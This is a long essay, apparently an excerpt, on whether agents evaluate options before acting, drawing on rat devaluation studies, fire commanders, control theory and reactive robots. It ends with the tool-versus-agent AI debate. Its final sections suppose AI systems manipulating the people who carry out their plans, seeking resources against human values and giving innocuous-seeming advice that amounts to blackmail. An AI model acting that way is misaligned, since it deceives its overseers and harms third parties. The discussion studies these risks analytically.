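Part of this last disagreement was about wording, and it narrowed when the proponents clarified that they meant only systems that aim for a high score, not all systems that use one. The difference can be tested. Suppose the company's delivery software counts a parcel as delivered once its barcode is scanned within 50 metres of the door, and a courier uses the software to compare her plans. Someone then tells her about the 50-metre rule. If she wants the parcels to arrive, she stops trusting the count for plans that involve scanning from the van, whereas if she wants a high count, those plans become her best option.

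## How people and animals propose and judge options

Psychologists find out what a rat is aiming for by changing how much it values its food, because they can't tell it something new as they could the courier.

### When a rat's food turns unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the second food. Experimenters usually do this by making a rat sick after it eats. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting food, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

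The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is now bad. They couldn't have learned during the test that the lever now produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. Sickness in general can't explain the difference between the groups either, because both had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

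This experiment applies the exchange test to an animal by changing the rat's objective without changing what it has learned about the lever. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the test also distinguishes between two old theories. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought animals learn what an action leads to, so they should press less once they stop wanting the food. According to Thorndike's law of effect, earlier rewards have already strengthened the pressing, and a later change in the food can't undo that.

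A rat that passes the test is acting on a predicted outcome and how much it currently values that outcome, but it isn't necessarily comparing options. It may think only of pressing the lever, anticipate the food and lose interest.

Rats can also fail to consider whether they want the outcome of an action. Adams reported in 1982 that after long training, rats kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat would reject the food if offered it. Psychologists call the continued pressing a habit.

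Long training isn't enough to produce a habit. In some of Bouton's experiments, the lever worked only while a tone was sounding. Rats that earned food during about half of the tones still passed the test after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can create a habit when the lever works all the time. Rats that earned food during every tone did form habits. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. This can't be the whole explanation, because habits formed either way when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box. Surprising rewards or new surroundings can also bring back sensitivity to the outcome, so a habit seems to suppress the rat's knowledge of what pressing leads to rather than erase it. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and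 colleagues, 2021) reports that this sensitivity appeared to grow with training when food depended on the number of presses.

The evidence that practice turns human choices into habits is weaker still. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in 2009, but *The evaluation of devaluation* lists three later attempts that failed to reproduce it and adds a fourth. The paper suggests that some apparent habits came from faulty procedures for making a reward less valuable. In the three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), people practised pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, people with three days of extra practice cut back as much as people with little practice. According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition makes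 responses feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to outcomes, and a loss of sensitivity may take weeks or months. It is still plausible that the courier's colleague, who has driven the same road for years, takes it out of habit, but researchers have had trouble producing such habits in the laboratory.

Brain damage in rats can remove the ability to act for an outcome while sparing habit, or the reverse. Drummond and Niv describe lesion studies in which rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, press a lever as much for food they no longer want as for food they do. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region, even heavily trained rats press less for food they no longer want. These lesions separate two ways of choosing an action, but they don't separate proposing an action from evaluating it.

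### Two controllers

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained such results with two controllers. The *model-based* controller, which depends on the prefrontal cortex, uses a world model to predict what each action would lead to. The *model-free* controller, in the dorsolateral striatum, stores one number for each action in each situation, learned from past rewards.

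Suppose the stored value of pressing is 1, and each press moves it a tenth of the way towards the reward that follows. An experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, so its value is −1. The model-based controller predicts the food and scores pressing at −1 immediately. The stored value is still 1, because the rat hasn't pressed since the change. In a test without food, the stored value falls to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two, as it would if the rat still liked the food.

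Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever controller is less uncertain, the planner or the stored values. In a simplified version, the error in a stored value after *n* rewarded presses is 1/√n, while the planner's error stays at 0.1 because it takes shortcuts. The planner is more reliable for the first 100 presses, and the stored value is more reliable after that. This would explain why habits take over with practice in the cases where they do.

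In this account, even a habit involves scores, since the model-free controller picks actions by their stored values, without predicting their outcomes. Later work has questioned whether habits need values at all. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a controller that learns to repeat whatever the animal usually does after a given sound. In simulations, this controller couldn't learn the task alone, because it kept choosing left and right at random. A value-based controller could learn alone, but the two learned faster together. A habit of this kind involves no evaluation once established, but forming it requires a process that does evaluate actions.

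Passing the devaluation test also turns out to require less planning than it seems to. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes an intermediate method, in which the animal stores how much time it can expect to spend in each later situation, counting distant ones less. It then multiplies these numbers by what each situation is currently worth:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

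Here M(s, s′) is the stored expectation of reaching s′ from s, and R(s′) is the worth of s′. Suppose a rat is at the entrance to a maze that leads to cheese, with M = 0.9 for reaching the cheese, R = 1 for the cheese, and R = 0 for everything else. If the cheese becomes worth −1, the value of entering changes from 0.9 to −0.9 immediately, without the rat imagining the route. Suppose instead that the cheese is still worth 1, but the rat starts halfway along and finds that the passage now leads to an empty room. The stored expectation at the entrance is still 0.9, so the rat would wrongly enter the maze for cheese. Only this second kind of change distinguishes the method from step-by-step lookahead, and people do have trouble adjusting to it.

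People can also use a world model after a choice instead of before it. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) reports evidence that people use their model after an outcome to work out what they should have done, then update their ratings of the options accordingly. The standard laboratory task can't distinguish this from planning ahead, because both lead to the same choices. Some people who appear to be planning may therefore be looking up values they worked out earlier.

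### Fire commanders seldom compare

Laboratory tasks usually give people a fixed set of options and plenty of time, but the fire commanders studied in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) had neither. The researchers interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents and identified 156 decisions where a commander could have acted differently. Commanders made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute.

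| How the commander decided | Oil pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and what to do | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 |

Commanders compared options in less than 12 percent of the cases. Nearly half of those comparisons came from a single fire at a pumping station, which lasted almost a week and was mostly discussed in groups. The commanders often denied having made a decision at all. Sometimes they couldn't name an alternative even when asked, and the interviewers had to suggest one.

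Klein and colleagues call their explanation the *recognition-primed decision model*. A commander recognises a situation as typical, which brings to mind what to expect and a short queue of actions, starting with the most usual. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action, then uses it, adjusts it or rejects it. The commander considers the next action only after rejecting the one before.

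A woman was hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought of using a harness, imagined turning her over to attach it, and rejected it as dangerous. He saw the same problem with a rescue strap and couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough. He then thought of a ladder belt, which buckles from behind, and gave the order to use it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options. The belt was made for people in thick coats, so she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but he hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer think of ropes as rescue equipment.

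These results refute the claim that skilled action requires comparing several options, but not the claim that it requires proposing and evaluating an option. The commander on the overpass did both, as a generate-and-test program does. Even one option can get a careful evaluation. Another commander considered only lifting an injured driver out through the severed roof of a car, and imagined it at least twice before giving the order.

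The larger group of 127 decisions is stronger evidence against the claim, because in most of them commanders reported neither comparing nor evaluating options. They seem to have acted on a policy. But these were familiar situations, and commanders did imagine trying out an action when the usual one didn't fit, as the more cautious claim about new problems predicts.

Interviews can't detect a comparison that a person made unconsciously or forgot, and the researchers didn't formally measure whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. But they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when they found no such comparison. They also chose hard cases, where one would expect more deliberation.

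### Which options come to mind

In *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018) suggested that good options, like those in the commander's queue, come to mind quickly because value narrows down the possibilities before planning begins. Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested a specific version of this idea in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They propose that people think of actions that have generally been good in the past, then choose among those few by working out how good each would be now.

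A simulation shows why this might be efficient. An agent has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions, each of which takes one unit to evaluate and 25 to perform. If the agent evaluates every action, it can perform the best one once. If it evaluates none, it can perform 41 actions but must choose them by their general value alone. If it evaluates five before each choice, it can perform 34. Unless general value perfectly predicts an action's value in the present case, the agent does best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions each time.

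Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing dinner after dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, chewy food and moist food. Participants named a dish, listed every food that had come to mind, and rated each one for how much they generally liked it and how suitable it was after surgery. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 percent scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13 percent below, compared with 49 and 33 percent for suitability. But 85 percent of the dishes people finally chose scored above the midpoint for suitability, and general liking had no clear effect on the final choice. In a follow-up, general liking was a better predictor of which foods came to mind than how often people ate them.

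People's tastes in food come with a lifetime of other associations, so the researchers also taught participants new values, with each month of the year worth between 1 and 12 points. They then asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. May is the best answer, regardless of its points. Months with high point values still came to mind more often, even though participants knew the points no longer mattered. Once a month had come to mind, its old value had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

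The effect was small. In three experiments, the odds of coming to mind were roughly 26 to 42 percent higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. When all the months lost points instead of gaining them, the researchers found no reliable effect. People also thought of the very worst months slightly more often than a pure preference for good ones would predict, so having an extreme value also makes a month more likely to come to mind.

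The bias toward thinking of good options is hard to reverse. Some people were asked to name the dinner they would least like, and others to name a favourite. The first group reported thinking of foods they liked more than six times as often as the second group reported thinking of foods they disliked. If value were just a label for searching memory, people should have found bad foods as easily as good ones.

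Past evaluations therefore influence a decision before the person has considered any candidates. These evaluations come from other situations, much like the priors that AlphaZero's network learned from earlier searches. In the exchange test, people's final choices adapted to the new objective, while their proposals continued to reflect the old one. The new objective also had some effect on the proposals, since suitable foods came to mind somewhat more often than unsuitable ones.

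Damage to the brain's system for evaluating options can also impair its ability to propose them. Morris and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon, in which patients with damage to a brain region crucial for storing values had trouble generating options. Morris and colleagues model proposing and choosing as separate steps "for convenience", but they expect that people really generate a few options, evaluate them, and decide whether to look for more.

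### A thought generator with assessors, or a network that settles

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more definite division of the brain in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). A *thought generator*, mainly in the cortex, produces one thought at a time, which may combine what a person sees, remembers and intends. Separate *thought assessors*, in areas such as the striatum and amygdala, predict how the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are older parts of the brain, will respond, for example with saliva or stress hormones. The older parts use these predictions to judge the thought. If they judge it good, it persists and any action in it goes ahead; otherwise it fades and the generator produces another. For instance, when the courier thinks of taking the bridge, her assessors may predict the stress of a traffic jam, so she thinks of the main road instead.

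Byrnes's main reason for separate assessors is that people learn their concepts during their lives. Genes can build a brainstem that reacts to pain or sugar, but they can't specify which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to mean "traffic jam". The assessors learn to connect such patterns to the brainstem's reactions. This argument supports a learned link between thoughts and innate reactions, but it doesn't show that a thought must be finished before it is assessed.

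Some computational neuroscientists think the brain finds solutions mostly by *parallel constraint satisfaction*. They argue that there are too many possible solutions to check individually. A plan with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so even 100 billion neurons sharing the work would each have to check about 10¹⁹. A network can instead represent each feature with a unit and connect every pair of units, using fewer than 5,000 connections whose strengths reflect how well the features go together. If taking the bridge fits with leaving early, activity in either unit strengthens activity in the other, while units for competing routes suppress each other. All the units adjust at the same time, and within perhaps a fifth of a second the network settles on a combination that fits together well, though not necessarily the best one.

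Each adjustment in such a network improves the overall fit, so the process resembles improving a single plan through small changes. No part of the network lists plans and scores them. Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis applies a similar idea to actions that compete while the body is preparing them.

The two views overlap. Byrnes's thought generator could settle on each thought by constraint satisfaction, and supporters of parallel settling believe that people also reason in slower steps, using the simplified picture that the parallel process provides. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing* combines elements of both views in a model where the same parts of the brain propose actions in habitual and deliberate behaviour. The two kinds of behaviour differ in how many rounds of proposing and predicting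 they involve. The remaining disagreement is about whether a separate part of the brain judges a thought after another part has formed it.

Timing could help settle this. If Byrnes is right, brain recordings should sometimes show an option clearly represented before any signal of its value appears, then fading if that value is low. If the brain settles on an option and its value together, the two signals should strengthen or weaken together from the start, as the path activations do in the Sokoban network.

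Briefly disrupting the assessors would be a stronger test. The patients with long-term damage who struggled to generate options fit both views, because Byrnes's generator learns from past assessments, so he too would expect it to produce worse ideas after years without them. But if researchers could switch off the assessors for a few seconds, a separate generator should keep proposing its usual options, and the person should accept bad ones that they would normally reject. If proposing and evaluating are one process, the proposals should get worse immediately.

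## Whether planning can be finished before acting begins

The fire commander on the overpass finished his plan before he gave the order, but the woman then slipped through the belt. John Pollock's *Planning Agents* lists two assumptions built into traditional planning programs: the planner has all the relevant knowledge when it begins, and nothing important happens except through the agent's own actions. Both are true of a Sudoku puzzle, so a solver can fill in the whole grid mentally before writing anything down. If either is false, the agent may learn something useful after its first action, too late to include it in a plan that is already complete.

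### Planning several steps and taking one

Engineers who run refineries and walking robots often use *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the system's new state, and plans again from there.

Suppose the van from the earlier example is one metre to the right of the centre of its lane and has three corrections left. The driver still pays for the square of each correction and the square of the distance from the centre after it. The best plan is to move left by 0.62, 0.23 and 0.08 metres. But after each of the first two corrections, a gust pushes the van one metre to the left or right, with equal chances. If both gusts push it to the right, its distance from the centre in metres is as follows:

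| | Fixed plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| After the first correction | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| After the first gust | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| After the second correction | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| After the second gust | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| After the third correction | 2.08 | 0.78 |

Averaged over all the possible gusts, the fixed plan costs 3.62 and replanning costs 1.72. Without wind, both would cost 0.62.

The driver could also do all the calculating before setting off, because the three fractions derived earlier (8/13 of the distance from the centre, then 3/5, then half) apply wherever the gusts have put the van. This rule also has a cost of 1.72. Planning can therefore finish before acting begins, even when outcomes are uncertain, if the plan includes an action for every situation that might arise.

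Receding-horizon control also keeps part of the original claim's order, in which planning comes before acting. The controller computes each correction before making it, though it starts the journey before it has finished planning the whole route.

Another reason to start early is that a complete search may take too long. In 1990, the computer scientist Richard Korf published search methods that commit to each move after a fixed amount of search. In the learning version, for each neighbouring place, the program adds the distance to that place and the estimated distance from there to the goal. It moves to the place with the lowest total and records that total as its new estimate for the place it is leaving.

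On the courier's map from the A* example, Korf's method scores junction A at 3 + 6 = 9 and junction B at 4 + 6 = 10, so she drives to A. From A, continuing through C scores 6 + 4 = 10 and turning back scores 3 + 9 = 12. She raises her estimate for A from 6 to 10, continues through C and arrives after 14 minutes. On her next trip, A scores 13 and B still scores 10, so she goes through B and arrives in 11 minutes. Korf's method found this route only after she had driven the slower one, whereas A* found it before she left the depot.

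Korf used his methods on puzzles too large for earlier searches of this kind. He also proved that, over repeated trips, this method learns the true costs along a shortest route if its initial estimates are never too high. The guarantee also requires that the goal stay reachable from everywhere the program might go. Sokoban doesn't meet this condition because some pushes can't be undone.

### Using the world in place of a plan

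Some researchers in the 1980s objected more strongly that much competent behaviour needs no plan at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple reactions, each connecting sensors to motors, and argued that a robot should keep sensing the world instead of relying on an internal model of it. His laboratory's robot Herbert collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving a signal that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If someone put a can in the hand, it closed on that can too, and Herbert had no plan that needed revising.

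The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a similar argument about people in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then paddle hard to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill and responds to the current. In Suchman's view, the plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use those skills, but it leaves out most of what the canoeist will do.

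Pengi, a 1987 program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It chose its moves based on what it could currently see, without making plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) explains that Pengi was "designed to lead a life", whereas planners solve puzzles once and for all. He rejects the label "reactive" because Pengi's visual system remembers a few places of interest between moves.

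Each of these examples relies on getting information from the world when it is needed. Herbert didn't have to remember whether it had reached a can, because it could detect this from its wheels and sensors. But a system can't observe the result of an action before taking it, so this approach works best where early mistakes do little harm or can be noticed in time to correct them. The canoeist inspects the rapids from the bank because some mistakes do serious harm and can't be noticed in time.

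### How large a complete set of reactions becomes

A *universal plan* specifies an immediate action for every possible situation. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that an agent using one chooses its next action after each step, whereas a traditional planner produces a sequence of actions. The van's three fractions are a very compact example. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that most universal plans would be impossibly large.

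Suppose a robot has *n* sensors, each of which reads yes or no, and every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. For a single yes-or-no decision, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ universal plans, since each situation can have either answer. A circuit with *g* logic gates can store such a plan, but there are at most

16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

different circuits of that size. To have enough circuits for all the plans, *g* must grow roughly as 2ⁿ does. With 30 sensors, most plans need at least about 20 million gates, and with 60 they need about 10¹⁶. The courier with thirty roads that may be clear or jammed would be well within a modern computer's reach, but twice as many roads would put her well outside it.

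Chapman replied that this argument is about arbitrary plans, and useful ones aren't arbitrary. The same counting would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. He took up a problem that Ginsberg had considered hard for universal plans, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman's program Blockhead copies any stack of blocks it is shown. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, but its central circuit had only 152 gates.

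Blockhead finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, then looks for another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table without checking what it is, then adds the block to the copy. It then moves up one place in the original stack and repeats. Most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements differ only in ways that Blockhead never checks.

Blockhead is a counterexample to the idea that handling many situations requires many reactions. But Chapman had worked out how to copy a stack before the program ran, just as someone had worked out the rule for placing queens. He also let Blockhead read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. He concedes that Pengi works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't cope with some kinds of new situation.

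Ginsberg's example of a new situation is a baby who keeps moving the first block while someone fetches the second. At first the person puts the block back. After a while, they may carry both blocks together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and they might treat their own baby differently from someone else's. Nobody would have listed all these responses in a table beforehand. Ginsberg accepts that one can plan in advance for every reasonably likely event. For anything else, a system has to plan again when the event occurs or remain limited by what its designer foresaw.

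If Ginsberg is right, planning can't always finish before acting begins, because some planning has to wait for events that the first actions reveal. He still says that an agent should look and think before each action, which is the order receding-horizon control follows.

### Acting in order to think

In the video game Tetris, players turn and shift falling pieces to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported in 1994 that players often turn a piece before they have had time to work out where it should go. A quarter turn on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about a second. Players also sometimes move a piece to the wall and back, apparently to check which column it is over. Kirsh and Maglio called these *epistemic actions*, because players use them to make thinking easier rather than to bring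 the piece closer to its place.

Maglio and Kirsh reported in 1996 that such extra turns become more common as players improve, so they are probably not just mistakes that players then correct.

The players still choose a place for the piece before letting it land, so they judge before making the move that matters most, though not before every move. In the hole-in-the-paper puzzle, the solver imagined cuts to avoid spoiling the sheet. But a Tetris player can easily turn a piece back, so trying a turn on the screen is better than imagining it.

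Paul Cisek, the neuroscientist who proposed the affordance competition hypothesis, has argued that the brain starts preparing movements before it has chosen a goal. In a 2005 experiment by Cisek and John Kalaska, monkeys saw two coloured spots and had to wait for a signal telling them which colour to reach for. While they waited, neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, showed activity for both directions. After the signal, activity for the correct direction grew and activity for the other fell.

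Cisek's result was an average over many trials, so the monkeys might have prepared one reach on some trials and the other reach on the rest. Brian Dekleva and colleagues examined individual trials in 2018 and found that the neurons represented only one reach at a time. The evidence for preparing several movements at once is therefore disputed. Even if Cisek is right, the monkeys in his experiment had chosen a reach before they moved.

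Experiments in which people change their minds are a better test of whether evaluation ends before action begins. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues reported one in 2009 in which people watched a cloud of flickering dots and moved a handle left or right to show which way it was drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On a small fraction of trials, the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to the other, and these swerves corrected mistakes more often than they caused them. Since nothing new had appeared on the screen, the researchers concluded that the brain had kept evaluating what it had already seen. In these trials, people started an action before they had finished evaluating it, which doesn't happen in receding-horizon control.

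### Leaving the actions to people

If a system could always finish planning before acting, people could let it plan and do the acting themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He suggests, though he says not with high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves "distinct, separable steps" of considering several actions and scoring each one before carrying any out.

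Karnofsky distinguishes an *agent*, which calculates which action would do best by some measure and then carries it out, from a *tool*, which does the same calculation but displays the action, its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to follow or ignore. If a programmer can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, any agent can become a tool, and Karnofsky thinks this would make a very capable AI much safer. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person who saw both on a screen could reject the first.

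One objection is that the AI must gather data to score its options, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answers that a tool would treat its existing data as fixed. If it needed more, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could decide. Once some kinds of request had proved safe, people could stop reviewing them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had already argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky quoted this argument and found it vague. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that designing a safe tool isn't much easier than designing a safe agent, regardless of how the two sound in English. He didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

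Critics have also questioned the display step. A chess program's full reason for recommending a pawn move may be a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. The program therefore has to select what to show the user, and somebody has to define a good explanation. If the program scores explanations by how satisfied the user feels, it may select a misleading one, much as a proposer can exploit a flawed evaluator. Google Maps avoids this problem because a driver can see at a glance whether a route is absurd.

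Other critics doubt that people would keep using tools. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post describes writing programs that answer a question, then letting the reliable ones act with as little human input as possible. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quantifies the incentive to remove human checks. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. A week of checking hardly matters in a medical trial that takes years, but any human check is too slow for share traders who compete over milliseconds. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with a goal, and Branwen cites him as arguing that specialised tools will still win economically.

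Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. A program can do better if it chooses which parts of an image to examine, how long to keep computing and which examples to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, for example, should choose more photographs of cats. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the answer to a question changes from no to yes at some point on a line, and a program has to locate that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand random examples, but only about ten if it can always test the middle of the remaining stretch.

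Branwen counts all these choices as actions. In that broad sense, a system can't compare its options before every action. If it had to compare options before choosing what to think about, it would first have to choose to think about that comparison, which would require another comparison, and it could never begin. Some of its choices must therefore come from a policy. A*, for example, uses a fixed rule to decide which junction to explore next, rather than running another search.

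The practical conclusion is weaker. Asking for a photograph of a cat is much less risky than driving a van, and Karnofsky's proposal already allows a tool a fixed set of safe ways to collect data. Branwen gives good reasons to expect that tools will often be slower and less capable than agents, but people could still decide to use them.

### Whether the danger is in the plans

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether it matters who carries out a plan. Ngo asked about a system that makes better plans than any person but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a very capable AI designs a molecular machine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory directly or a person retypes it into an email. He thought the danger comes from finding a plan that steers the world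 to a particular result, because the plan leads to that result whoever carries it out.

Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he pointed out that if someone described the real world to it, it would produce dangerous plans with no change to its workings. Nate Soares, who was moderating, said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that a single extra command would remove it.

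Ngo next suggested that training might produce a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, especially if the system could output only a short, general plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 percent would be lethal in a system able to design such machines. He also said that a short plan is harmless if it was easy to find, but if finding it took a detailed understanding of the world, the system had to steer through all that detail.

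Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later post based on a conversation with John Wentworth, develops this argument without any agent, using a hypothetical list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. According to the post, most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. Someone who asks an AI for a plan and intends to reject bad ones may have to read a great many plans and may not recognise which are bad.

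Ngo's reply in the comments is the best objection to this. He replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it is plainly wrong about chess. Ngo accepts it for taking over the galaxy, so it needs a further premise about how hard a task must be or how much it must involve acting in the world, and the post doesn't specify whether curing cancer qualifies. He agrees that a system that pursues goals in the world would do many of these tasks better, but he questions whether the first system able to do a given task well must be of that kind. Evolution shaped people to pursue goals in the world far more than to do science, so a machine might surpass them at science while being much worse at gaining power.

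In the earlier conversation, Yudkowsky answered that such abilities overlap more than they seem to, so a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. He called a narrow system that could design molecular machines one of the more plausible miracles, but he didn't expect it. The chess networks that play well from a single evaluation slightly support Ngo's view, since many people had thought such play required search. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, so this is weak evidence about cancer. I think Ngo is right that the argument doesn't establish where the danger begins, and Yudkowsky is right that having a person carry out the plan doesn't remove it.

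Another comment on Arnold's post points out that even for chess, an AI can't write out a complete plan, because it would need a reply to everything the opponent might do. The commenter expects it to say something like "open with the queen's pawn, look at the board, then ask me again". This works like a receding-horizon controller, with the person carrying out the first step of each plan before the AI makes a new one. The person can refuse any step, as Karnofsky wanted, but has to judge it before the later steps exist. In the commenter's example, the AI's first advice is to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. This sounds harmless, but the grandmaster takes it as a threat to reveal an affair and loses on purpose.
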